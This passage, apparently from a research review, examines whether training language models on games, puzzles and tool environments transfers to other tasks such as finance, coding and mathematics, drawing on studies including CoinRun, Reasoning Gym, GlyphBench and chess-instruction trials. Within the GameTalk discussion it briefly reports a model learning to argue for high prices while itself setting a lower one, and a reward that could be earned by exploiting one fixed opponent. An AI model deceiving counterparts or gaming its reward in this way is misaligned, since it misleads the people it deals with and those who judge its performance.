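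CAST's advantage over DAPO is more convincing on WebShop than on ALFWorld. On WebShop, CAST scored 5.7 points higher after training on Sokoban, 6.3 after Minesweeper and 6.1 after Rush Hour. On ALFWorld, the differences were 1.1, −1.3 and 22.8 points, so nearly all of the average advantage came from training on Rush Hour, after which the DAPO model did unusually badly. About a third of the WebShop advantage, however, comes from DAPO scoring 2.2 points below the untrained model.

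The models trained with CAST were also the best at the puzzles, so they may have transferred more because they had learned more. But puzzle skill was a poor guide to transfer in the other Rush Hour results, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. The GRPO model solved 53.8% of its puzzles and scored 27.9% on ALFWorld, while the GSPO model solved 24.8% and scored 40.0%. Comparing CAST and DAPO models trained to the same puzzle score would test the explanation more clearly.

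Wang and colleagues illustrate the change in behaviour with a request for a walnut sofa table under $260. The untrained model bought a brown table from a page with no choice of colour. The model trained on Sokoban opened an unsuitable product, went back, searched again and selected walnut before buying. Sokoban also has irreversible moves, which a careful player checks before making. This is only one purchase, and the model had called the product that earned full marks a night stand.

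Both outside tests used the same loop as the puzzles, with one written action per turn, so they do not show whether the skill would transfer to a different harness. The method also needs a solver, and no practical one exists for a board game such as 1830. For Rush Hour, Wang and colleagues replaced the exact solver with a trained network that estimates how good a position is, and the puzzle score fell only slightly. They did not report how well that version transferred.

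### Locating errors in a web application

Tasks such as writing software have no solver, but an evaluator can still identify which requirements the work fails to meet and where the fault probably lies. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-billion-parameter model to write small interactive web applications. A language model checks the code against a list of required functions. An application scores 0 if its format or code is invalid, 0.1 if it would fail to run, and between 0.2 and 1 if it runs, depending on how many requirements it misses and how badly.

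The evaluator also marks the code responsible for each failure. When an application is worse than the others in its group, training pushes three times as hard against the faulty code as against unrelated code. When it is better than the others, the faulty code gets the normal amount of credit and the rest gets 20% more. Jin and colleagues compared versions of this feedback on MiniAppBench, a test of web applications:

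| Training | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.85 |
| Reward only if every requirement is met | 27.00 |
| Graded reward | 33.00 |
| Graded reward and located errors | 41.25 |
| Graded reward, with faulty code always penalized | 37.00 |

An all-or-nothing reward gave almost no improvement, because an application with one small fault received the same reward as one that did not run. Locating the errors helped more than grading the result. However, more criticism is not always better, since the last version, which penalized the faults in an otherwise superior application, lost 4.25 points.

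Outside web applications, the gains were small. Compared with supervised training, the final model improved by 2.20 points on code editing, 1.65 on following instructions over several turns, 2.20 on reasoning about long documents, 1.83 on a test of reliable knowledge and 0.26 on competition mathematics. Jin and colleagues call this consistent with transferable skills, and it does show that specialized training did not lower scores on these tests. But they ran the tests only on the final version, so the results don't show that the located errors caused the gains. The all-or-nothing version might have improved just as much on code editing.

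### Extra rewards for conversation

Adding a reward for a sensible intermediate skill can also make a model worse at the task. In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to talk with an opponent before a game of rock-paper-scissors. They barred the model from playing paper, without telling the opponent, to make it rely on the conversation.

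They tried two additional rewards. The first was for predicting the opponent's move accurately. It compared the probabilities the model gave for each move with the opponent's actual probabilities. The second was for influence, measured as the best average score available against the opponent's actual probabilities. With 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, the best average score against an opponent that chooses at random is 1. If the conversation persuades the opponent to play scissors 80% of the time and rock and paper 10% each, playing rock scores 1.7 on average.

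| Training | Games won (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.3 |
| Reward for the game only | 41.7 |
| Game and accurate prediction | 21.2 |
| Game and influence | 56.1 |

Rewarding prediction improved the model's predictions but cut its win rate by about half. One reason may be that a correct prediction is not always useful. A model that correctly predicts rock but cannot play paper can do no better than draw. Influence is tied more closely to winning because it measures the highest score the model could obtain. The model trained to influence its opponent learned to do so, even though it predicted moves less accurately than the untrained model.

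The model also began to write short, unnatural messages. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues added a small reward for natural conversation, which improved the messages and left the win rate at 56.9%. In a pricing game, one model trained with these rewards learned to argue for high prices while setting a lower price itself.

These results show that rewards can favor one conversational skill over another within a game, but they provide no evidence of transfer because the reported tests used the training games. The opponent was also a fixed copy of the same Llama model. A phrase that reliably leads this opponent to play scissors could have earned much of the reward for influence, yet it might have no effect on other opponents.

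## The number and variety of games and levels

A model that always trains against the same opponent can win by exploiting that opponent's habits. Similarly, if the levels never change, the model can learn those levels instead of the game.

In one level of a platform game, the player might have to jump over a pit after 14 steps. A model could memorize "in the level with the red sky, jump after 14 steps", or it could learn the general rule "jump when there is a pit ahead". If the game has ten levels, the memorized rule helps in a tenth of attempts, which is frequently enough for training to strengthen it. If the game has 10,000 levels, it helps in one attempt in 10,000, while the general rule helps wherever there is a pit.

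A designer can add more levels, games or kinds of interface. A new level changes only the goal or the starting position, a new game changes what actions do, and a new interface changes which actions are available or what the model observes. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that more tasks under the same rules mainly improve performance under those rules, and that agents need practice with different rules to cope with unfamiliar ones. They count both new games and new interfaces as new environments, but a designer can vary the two separately, for example by giving one game several interfaces or many games the same interface. Theirs is a position paper, so evidence for the claim has to come from other work.

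### More levels of one game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. They trained two kinds of network on different numbers of levels, then measured the percentage of new levels each network solved.

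| Levels in training | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks nearly mastered those levels but failed a third of the new ones. Every network trained for 256 million time steps, so the improvement on new levels came from more varied training levels, not longer training.

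The number of training levels needed for a network to do as well on new levels as on old ones depends on the network and the game. After training on 4,000 levels, the larger network did almost as well on new levels, while the small one still did 12 points worse. In a maze game, a version of the larger network with added memory still did 12 points worse on new mazes after training on 16,000, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000.

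The network also did better on new levels when the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random one, probably because a memorized sequence fails as soon as one move goes wrong. But extra levels teach a network to ignore only what varies between them. The coin is at the far right of every CoinRun level, so adding more of these levels can't teach a network whether the goal is to get the coin or to run to the right. A later experiment with displaced coins exposed this weakness.

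Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, and trained a separate network for each game. Networks needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order and every attempt started from the first. The networks learned to get through the early levels of most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

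These were small networks trained from scratch, so they had to learn from pixels what a wall or a pit is. A language model starts with that knowledge and may need far fewer levels, so these counts are not suitable targets for designers.

The railroad game 1830 offers little variety of this kind. If only the turn order is random, as NerdHeadz says, every game starts from nearly the same position, and any other variety has to come from the other players. The single-turn version may have had more variety than the multi-turn version, since positions drawn from many different games would each work like a new level. The published Diplomacy run had even less variety, because the model always played France against the same opponent.

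*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a larger model trained on the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail. After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the model's success rate rose from 34.4% to 80.0% on one side quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% on another, neither of which it had practised. The survey classes this as generalization to new tasks in a familiar game. The Procgen and CoinRun results are of the same type, and they are evidence that more levels improve near transfer, but they do not address far transfer.

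### More games

Training on one or two games usually brings small gains on other tasks. Google's *GRL* (2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban and Tetris raised scores on those games by 2% to 56%. Scores rose by 3% to 7% on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and by about 6% on the online store WebShop, where results were unstable.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, separated the number of games from the number of levels. They wrote 400 environments (the games), each of which generates endless problems (the levels) of one type, such as sorting a list, integrating a function or solving a Sudoku. The model answers in a single turn and cannot run code. They set aside 50 environments for testing and trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. All four models did better on the unseen environments as the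 set grew. Because even one environment supplies unlimited problems, more levels could not have replaced the additional games.

However, they used only one set of each size. A set of 256 is also much more likely than a set of one to contain a problem closely related to a test problem. Practice at sorting lists, for example, might help with counting the swaps that a sort requires. Some of the gain could therefore come from these related problems rather than from a more general skill. Reporting results separately for test problems with no closely related training problem would help settle this.

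Zeng and colleagues also tested for more distant transfer. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 points. Further training on the original problems added only 0.49 points, even though it used more than three times as much computing power. But they didn't repeat this test with a smaller set of environments, and almost any new problems might have helped a model that had stopped improving on its old ones.

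The range of difficulty within each environment mattered too. Each environment began with its easiest problems and added harder ones whenever the model solved 90% of the hardest so far. When the researchers instead used a fixed range of difficulty in 256 environments, all four models did worse, even though that range included every level the adaptive version reached.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 20,000 artificial problems, spread across four kinds of coding task, with training on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. The artificial problems led to better results on mathematics benchmarks. This is weaker evidence that variety helps, because the two collections also differed in content.

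In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues trained models through self-play on conventional games. They compared models trained on one game with a model trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and negotiation together. The model trained on all three had the highest average across those games and three new ones. The figures below are win rates in the new games.

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
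| Before training | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |
| Trained on three games | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

The rise from 0.2% to 99.8% in Pig Dice seems to come from the model learning to make legal moves, since ordinary instruction training has nearly the same effect. Compared with the instruction-trained model, the gains from the three games are 2 to 9 points. Training on several games therefore seems to help with other games, but less than the comparison with the untrained model suggests.

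### Why poor game players improved at algebra

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, tested whether training on one category of problem helps with others. Their library of the same name contains more than 100 task generators, each with a program that checks the answers, in categories that include algebra, logic, geometry, graphs and games. All the tasks, including the games, are single-turn.

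They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one category at a time. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.0, and correct formatting earned 0.2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where they published no result. "Cognition" includes visual concepts written out as text, and ARC consists of puzzles about how one grid changes into another.

| Test category | Before training | Trained on games | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic |
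|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.83 | 45.61 | 52.89 | – |
| Cognition | 11.62 | 24.71 | – | 24.94 |
| Geometry | 0.83 | 6.83 | 23.17 | – |
| Graphs | 19.81 | 22.49 | – | 28.86 |
| ARC | 6.49 | 4.26 | – | – |

Game training raised scores by 21.8 percentage points on algebra (a relative increase of 91%) and 13.1 percentage points on cognition (a relative increase of 113%). The paper writes the percentage-point gains as 21.8% and 13.1%.

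The model nevertheless learned the games poorly. Its training reward stopped rising early, which Stojanovski and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of visual and spatial reasoning from text. In a related experiment, a model trained on some of the games improved only from zero to 3.3% on a game it had not practised.

A model cannot transfer a game skill to algebra if it never learned that skill. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the model learned to satisfy constraints, which is possible if it made partial progress that rarely led to a correct solution. It could also have learned something that has little to do with games, such as formatting its answer as required or finishing its reasoning. The results on cognition favour a shared cause of this kind, because training on logic and training on games produced similar gains (13.3 and 13.1 points) despite the different material.

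Both models earned the same reward for format, but the model trained on algorithms gained 22.3 points on geometry, while the model trained on games gained 6.0. The content of the training must therefore have contributed to the difference. Training a third model with a reward for format alone would show how much of the algebra gain requires solving games.

The starting model also mattered. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematical categories, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, an established benchmark, while a Llama model of about the same size gained 1.1. On GSM8K, a test of simpler word problems, both gained 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

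### One model trained on 100 games

In *GLYPHBENCH*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on many multi-turn games and then tested it on Reasoning Gym. GlyphBench has 362 tasks in nine families, including mazes, dungeon exploration, survival games and versions of the Procgen games. The model receives a grid of characters, a key to the symbols and a status display, and replies with a named action. Most tasks last no more than 512 steps and give a total reward between −1 and 1.

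The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks for 100 updates. Each update used 1,024 attempts, so the model made about 1,000 attempts per game in total. Its average reward on new levels of the same games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, which shows near transfer. Rewards improved in every family of games, although the average for the Procgen games stayed below zero. The researchers did not test the model on unfamiliar games in the collection.

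The tests outside GlyphBench gave mixed results. The figures are percentages of correct solutions. The limit per answer is 32,768 tokens in the first row and about half that in the individual Reasoning Gym categories.

| Test | Before training | After training on 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, all problems | 56.04 | 63.48 |
| Reasoning Gym, ARC | 38.22 | 52.89 |
| Reasoning Gym, graphs | 78.20 | 86.93 |
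| Reasoning Gym, algebra | 71.00 | 79.22 |
| Reasoning Gym, cognition | 37.86 | 40.57 |
| Competition mathematics | 78.55 | 78.42 |
| Software repair, SWE-bench Verified | 9.60 | 7.20 |
| Software repair, SWE-bench Pro | 7.99 | 8.85 |

The changes in competition mathematics and software repair are too small to distinguish from chance. The gain on Reasoning Gym is much clearer, and scores also rose on the 23 tasks that were not games.

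Part of the Reasoning Gym gain may come from the model finishing more answers within the length limit. Before training, 22.55% of its answers hit the limit, compared with 6.54% afterwards. If 46% of the additional finished answers were correct, they would account for the whole improvement. The large gain on ARC suggests a more specific cause. ARC puzzles, like the 100 training games, are grids written as text, so practice at reading such grids could have helped.

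Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained the same starting model on 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. The mathematics model scored 62.29% on Reasoning Gym and the coding model scored 58.98%, both below the game-trained model. The game-trained model led the mathematics model by 1.19 points, but this compares one training run of each kind, and the mathematics model scored higher when answers had to be shorter.

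The comparison also gave the games an advantage in variety. The games kept producing new levels, while the mathematics model trained repeatedly on the same 100 problems, and on single answers rather than sequences of moves. The result therefore doesn't show that games are better training material than mathematics. A fairer test would use thousands of mathematics problems.

In a separate experiment on Snake, the outcome depended strongly on settings outside the environment. Each run was limited to 6,144 attempts, which allowed 192 updates when attempts were compared in groups of 32, but only 12 with groups of 512. With groups of 32 on the easy version, a fivefold increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, raised the final reward from 0.587 to 0.900. With groups of 512 and double that higher rate, the reward reached 0.613 and then fell to 0.015. A designer who tried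 only one of these settings could misjudge how useful Snake is as a training game.

### When games interfere with each other

Adding games can also do harm if learning one game makes a model worse at another. One possible cause is a lack of capacity. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes a network trained to predict what happens next in 26 Atari games. The network did worse than separate networks for each game because it had to divide its capacity among 26 sets of rules. But training on all the games together also protected it from overfitting. Its results did not suffer when it was made larger, as those of the single-game networks eventually did.

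*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. Researchers trained a network with 27 million parameters on a mix of arithmetic, Sudoku, mazes and the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid. The network improved at arithmetic throughout training but never solved a Sudoku or maze in testing. This was one run that stopped early, and the paper does not treat it as evidence that mixed training is generally ineffective.

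Capacity is probably less of a problem for language models, which typically have billions of parameters. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) trained models on records of eight card games together and concluded that one model could master several of them. Those models learned by imitation, however. In reinforcement learning, if one game gives rewards of up to 1,000 and another up to 1, the larger rewards can dominate the updates. GRPO reduces this imbalance by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The GlyphBench experiment left out that division, so it was important that its games shared a reward range of −1 to 1.

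Mixing games can also benefit some of them more than others. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) used versions of Qwen3.5-4B that each specialized in one game. Performance on visual and spatial games was best without transfer from other games, while performance on verbal games generally improved with transfer from the spatial ones. A text adventure about moving between rooms and using objects was an especially good source, which the paper attributes to the planning it requires. A designer who wants transfer may therefore gain more from one well-chosen game than from several poorly chosen ones.

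A low score after mixed training does not prove interference, because the model may have had less practice at that game. GlyphBench's 100-game run gave each game about a sixth of the attempts used in each Snake run. To detect interference, researchers would have to give the specialist and the mixed model the same number of attempts at the game used to compare them.

### More kinds of interface

GlyphBench varies the rules of its games but presents them all through one interface, so a model can practise 100 games and still learn only one way of reading a situation and acting on it. In office work, by contrast, an analyst may do the same calculation through different interfaces, such as a database, a spreadsheet or a search tool.

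*EnvFactory* (2026) tests variety in tools directly. Researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 50, 75 or 85 simulated tool environments, using supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. All three models improved on a test of multi-turn tool use each time the number of environments rose. *EnvFactory* reports diminishing returns because the step from 75 to 85 helped less than the step from 50 to 75. But the second step added only 10 environments, while the first added 25, so a smaller gain would be expected even if every environment helped equally. The larger sets may also have contained more tasks.

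The earlier results also suggest that variety in training helps transfer. Training in three harnesses improved performance in OpenClaw and Codex much more than training in ZeroClaw alone. Training with DIVE's mixture of hundreds of tools raised the finance score, while practice with two search tools barely changed it.

The most relevant evidence for far transfer to financial research thus comes from varying the interface, because DIVE's models improved at it even though their training included no finance tasks. There is good evidence that training on more games helps with other games and puzzles, but less that it helps with practical work, as GlyphBench's results on software repair illustrate. The evidence for adding levels covers only transfer to new levels of the same game.

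None of these experiments compares the three kinds of variety directly. Researchers could train one model on the railroad game 1830 with many different maps, another on ten business games, and a third on 1830 with ten sets of tools. If all three had the same number of attempts and then took the same finance test, their scores would show which kind of variety helped most on that test.

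## When reasoning learned on one task helps on another

Transfer is uneven in both people and language models. Psychologists have studied transfer since 1901, and their earliest explanation is still a good starting point for understanding it in both.

### Identical elements and general strategies

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested people on one task, trained them on a similar one and tested them again. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s, then marked other kinds of words. In another, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. All but one person improved more on shapes like those in the training than on other shapes.

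They proposed that practice carries over only where two tasks share "identical elements". These elements can be quite abstract. For example, someone who discovers that they always guess too low may learn to add a little, which helps with triangles as well as rectangles.

The rival view is that practice strengthens general abilities, such as planning or concentration, which then help with any task that needs them. *CrossTrace* (2026) makes a similar case for language models. A model trained on examples of scientific reasoning, half from biomedicine and half from computer science, nearly matched models trained on either field alone. The paper proposes that the mixed model learned to break problems into steps, tie each step to evidence and keep the steps consistent. But that model trained on examples from both fields, and half as many examples from each may have been enough to learn it.

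The two views overlap, because a strategy such as checking a figure before using it can itself be a shared element. But if transfer depends on identical elements, training should help only on the steps that both tasks contain. If general abilities transfer, it should also help on tasks that require planning but share no particular step with the training.

### What 1830 shares with a search of company filings

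The table below applies the idea to the railroad game. It assumes that the multi-turn version had tools that returned facts on request, as in the company's Diplomacy training, and that the single-turn version supplied the whole position.

| Step in a filing search | Practised in multi-turn 1830? | Practised in single-turn 1830? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which facts to request | Yes | No |
| Write a valid request to a tool | Yes | No |
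| Read the result and decide whether to look further | Yes | No |
| Compare figures and calculate | Yes | Yes |
| Find the right company report and year | No | No |
| Interpret accounting terms | No | No |
| Write an answer with sources | No | No |

The game also has steps that a filing search lacks, such as predicting rivals' trades and choosing where to lay track.

Both views can explain why only the multi-turn version improved at finance. It shared more steps with the test, and it also gave the model more practice at planning and persistence. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by comparing results across question types. Shared steps would help more with finding stated figures than with financial modeling. A general improvement in planning should also appear on long problems without tools.

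The same improvement on the steps two tasks share can raise the final score by very different amounts. Suppose a finance question takes ten steps, six of which the game also trains, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. Training on the game raises the success rate on each of those six steps from 90% to 98%.

| Success rate on each of the four other steps | Questions correct before | Questions correct after |
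|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.9⁶ × 0.7⁴ = 13% | 0.98⁶ × 0.7⁴ = 21% |
| 95% | 0.9⁶ × 0.95⁴ = 43% | 0.98⁶ × 0.95⁴ = 72% |

The model learned the same thing in both rows but gained 9 points in one and 29 in the other. A model that already understands accounting would benefit far more from better tool use than one that does not.

### Chess lessons and schoolwork

Advocates of game training often cite human experience, as Duffy did in describing colleagues' memories of what games had taught them. Controlled studies of people are less encouraging. In *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016), the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of studies of chess lessons in schools. Children who learned chess outscored the comparison groups by 0.34 standard deviations overall, by 0.38 in mathematics and by 0.25 in literacy. The overall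 difference would move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile.

Most of these studies compared the chess players with children who had their usual lessons. A new activity, an enthusiastic instructor or a teacher's expectations could therefore have raised the scores. A better comparison is an active control group, which does another engaging activity. Only one chess study had such a group, and it found an effect of just 0.10 standard deviations. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) had more data on music lessons and on working memory training, which involves exercises in holding and using information.

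| Training and test | Compared with no special activity | Compared with another engaging activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music, tests of other skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, tests of other skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Far transfer almost disappeared with the better comparison, while near transfer hardly changed. The theory of identical elements would predict this, since memory tasks share many steps with one another.

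In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Aksayli and colleagues applied stricter standards and kept only nine chess studies. The average effect fell to 0.13, and to 0.05 in the three studies with active controls. The margin of error on the last figure runs from −0.15 to 0.25, so a small benefit remains possible. They concluded that far transfer was zero across all types of training after correcting for placebo effects and publication bias (journals' tendency to publish positive results). Their method favoured that conclusion, because when a test found no clear effect, they generally used the corrected estimate closest to zero. But for working-memory training, the most studied type, the estimate with active controls was only 0.03 even before the correction for publication bias.

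Sala and Gobet also ran two experiments in Italian schools, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In the larger one, 53 children took 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 took checkers lessons and 98 had only their normal classes. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 out of 6 on a mathematics test, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83. None of the differences was statistically significant. A six-question test could easily miss a small effect, but a trial in England with almost 4,000 pupils also found no benefit a year after the lessons ended.

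*Training of Executive Functions in Children*, a meta-analysis of exercises in skills such as self-control and attention, reports more encouraging results, with both near and far transfer. But given the music and working memory results, it is unclear how much of that far transfer would remain if the exercises were compared with another engaging activity.

Chess lessons may improve math skills more when they include some mathematics. *Can Chess Improve Math Skills?* describes a 2026 trial that randomly assigned 42 American classrooms to chess or a control group. The 32 weekly lessons explicitly linked chess to patterns, geometry and graphing. The overall effects narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06 to 0.08), but fourth-graders improved significantly in graphing and patterns. Subgroup results are more likely to be due to chance, so the trial only modestly supports the idea that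 adding shared steps produces transfer.

A language model cannot be excited by a new activity, so the placebo problem does not apply to it directly. But almost any training may teach a model to finish its answers or format them properly. Training a second model on a different task in the same harness would control for these effects, as the checkers lessons in Italy did for the placebo effect.

### Changed rules in a card game

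Research on language models has found that transfer depends heavily on the training method. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning by changing the rules after training and testing the models again. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts images.

In their card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained the change. With a queen, a 2 and two 3s, the training rule allows 10 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 24. Under the new rule the same equation gives 30, so the model needs another, such as 12 × 2 + 3 − 3. In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and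 was tested with relative ones such as "slightly left".

The figures below are percentages of card games solved, or of individual navigation steps chosen correctly, under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
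| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

In every case, reinforcement learning improved performance and supervised training reduced it. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably occurred because the model had learned always to answer with a compass direction. Such a model will fail when the only valid answers are left and right, even if it can find the correct route.

The paper's title overstates the difference. The card-game gains were only 3 or 3.5 points, and the test measured near transfer, since only the rules changed. Chu and colleagues also needed some supervised training first to make the model's output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

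In the same study, a checking program told the model what was wrong with each answer and let it try again. The number of attempts was part of the environment's design, and allowing more of them improved performance under the new rules. A single-turn environment would have left out this feedback.

### Mathematics training and the transferability index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested for transfer to more distant tasks. They compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most that had improved at mathematics had not improved at other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained by imitation. Because the models differed in many other ways, the researchers then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone.

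One version of the model learned through reinforcement learning (GRPO), with rewards for correct answers. Two others learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions, one using solutions with long reasoning and the other using solutions without it. The table shows averages of the individual test scores. "Other reasoning" covers science, coding, planning and medical questions, and "non-reasoning" covers conversation, common sense, following instructions and detecting false statements.

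| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation with long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation without long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Imitation with long reasoning scored within 4 points of reinforcement learning on mathematics but 32 points below it on non-reasoning tasks. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores would have missed most of the difference between the two methods.

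Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with a transferability index:

relative gain on a test = (score after − score before) ÷ score before

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics)

A positive index means that the model improved on other tasks, and 100 means that its relative improvement on them was as large as in mathematics. On non-reasoning tasks, the index was +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for imitation with long reasoning.

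The index can mislead when the gain on mathematics is small, because that gain is the denominator. The model trained by imitation without long reasoning had a relative gain of only 18% on mathematics. Its index for other reasoning was +742, by far the highest, although its average score on those tasks was the lowest of the three trained models.

Relative gains also give a lot of weight to tests with a low starting score. On the planning test, all three trained models rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 70%, a relative gain of more than 500%. The paper reports an index for other reasoning of 80 for reinforcement learning and 69 for imitation with long reasoning, but recalculating it from the published scores gives 84 and 86, which makes the two methods about equal. Without the planning test, the recalculated figures are 15 and about zero. Reinforcement learning therefore has a modest advantage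 in other reasoning, largely because of coding, where it raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6% while imitation lowered it to 21.9%.

A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at a 2026 conference, instead attributes the transfer to on-policy training. In on-policy training, a model learns from text it wrote itself, through either reinforcement learning or supervised training. The model already assigns this text a fairly high probability, so learning from it requires smaller changes. Learning to copy another model's solutions can require large changes to how the model writes, which may damage abilities unrelated to mathematics.

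The measurements of internal change only partly support this account. Reinforcement learning shifted the model's internal activity on mathematics by 8.5 units, compared with 19.2 for imitation with long reasoning. On non-reasoning tasks, however, the shifts were almost the same (36.9 and 38.2), so their size cannot explain why one model improved on those tasks and the other lost more than half its score.

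Other work suggests that transfer depends on the training examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering supervised training data to narrow the generalization gap with RL. DIVE's gains in finance, which came mostly from imitation, suggest that skills learned by imitation can transfer well when the examples are varied.

The training method also affects transfer, which is further evidence against the strong claim about environments. But the training method probably doesn't explain the railroad result, because both versions of that model were trained with reinforcement learning.

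### Which subjects benefit from training on others

The effect of training also depends on the subject of the test. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six subjects:

- mathematics, mostly from competitions;
- code, tested by running the program;
- science questions from the web;
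- logic, including grid puzzles and ordering puzzles;
- simulation, which means predicting what a program will output, or which input it received, without running it;
- tables, with questions about the figures in them.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters either on 3,000 problems from a single subject or on all 18,000 problems together. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Each run continued until the score on held-out problems stopped rising.

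Training on other subjects readily improved the models' performance in mathematics, code and science, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved meaningfully only with direct training. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the models' earlier training, which contained a lot of mathematics, code and science but little of the other three. The ten-step example suggests how this could work: a model that already knows most of the steps in a mathematics problem can benefit from learning to reason slightly more carefully on other tasks, but more care helps little if the model can't do the steps specific to a logic puzzle. The experiment did not vary the models' earlier training, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

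This makes it easy for training to transfer to mathematics. Many studies of game training, including *SPIRAL* and *Play to Generalize*, rely heavily on mathematics tests. If mathematics scores improve after training on almost any kind of reasoning, a higher score is only weak evidence that a game would help with less familiar work.

Removing training problems that were too easy or unreliable improved results within a subject but reduced transfer to other subjects. A designer who selects levels only by how quickly the model improves at the game could therefore get less transfer.

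### What the result on tables means for finance

Training on mathematics or logic did little to help models read the tables in Guru, which is a reason for caution about teaching finance through games. Guru's table questions come from two collections, HiTab and MultiHierTT, the second of which uses companies' financial reports. The tables have nested headings, so a figure might belong to one division, in one year, under one category of cost.

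rLLM's large gain on Snorkel's finance benchmark came from training on similar tables, as Guru's results would predict. A railroad game would probably not provide the same benefit unless it displayed company accounts in a similar form.

Guru's questions, however, include the table in the prompt, and the model has no tools. A finance test with tools also requires skill at searching and querying. Practice in unrelated subjects can improve that skill, as it seems to have done for DIVE's models. If the railroad game did improve financial research, the gain probably came more from finding and querying information than from reading tables.

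Which subjects benefit from training on other tasks may also change over time. Qwen2.5 is an old model, and newer ones may have seen many more tables in their earlier training. If transfer depends on familiarity with the subject, training on other tasks could come to help with tables as much as it helped with mathematics in 2025.

### When written reasoning helps with longer problems

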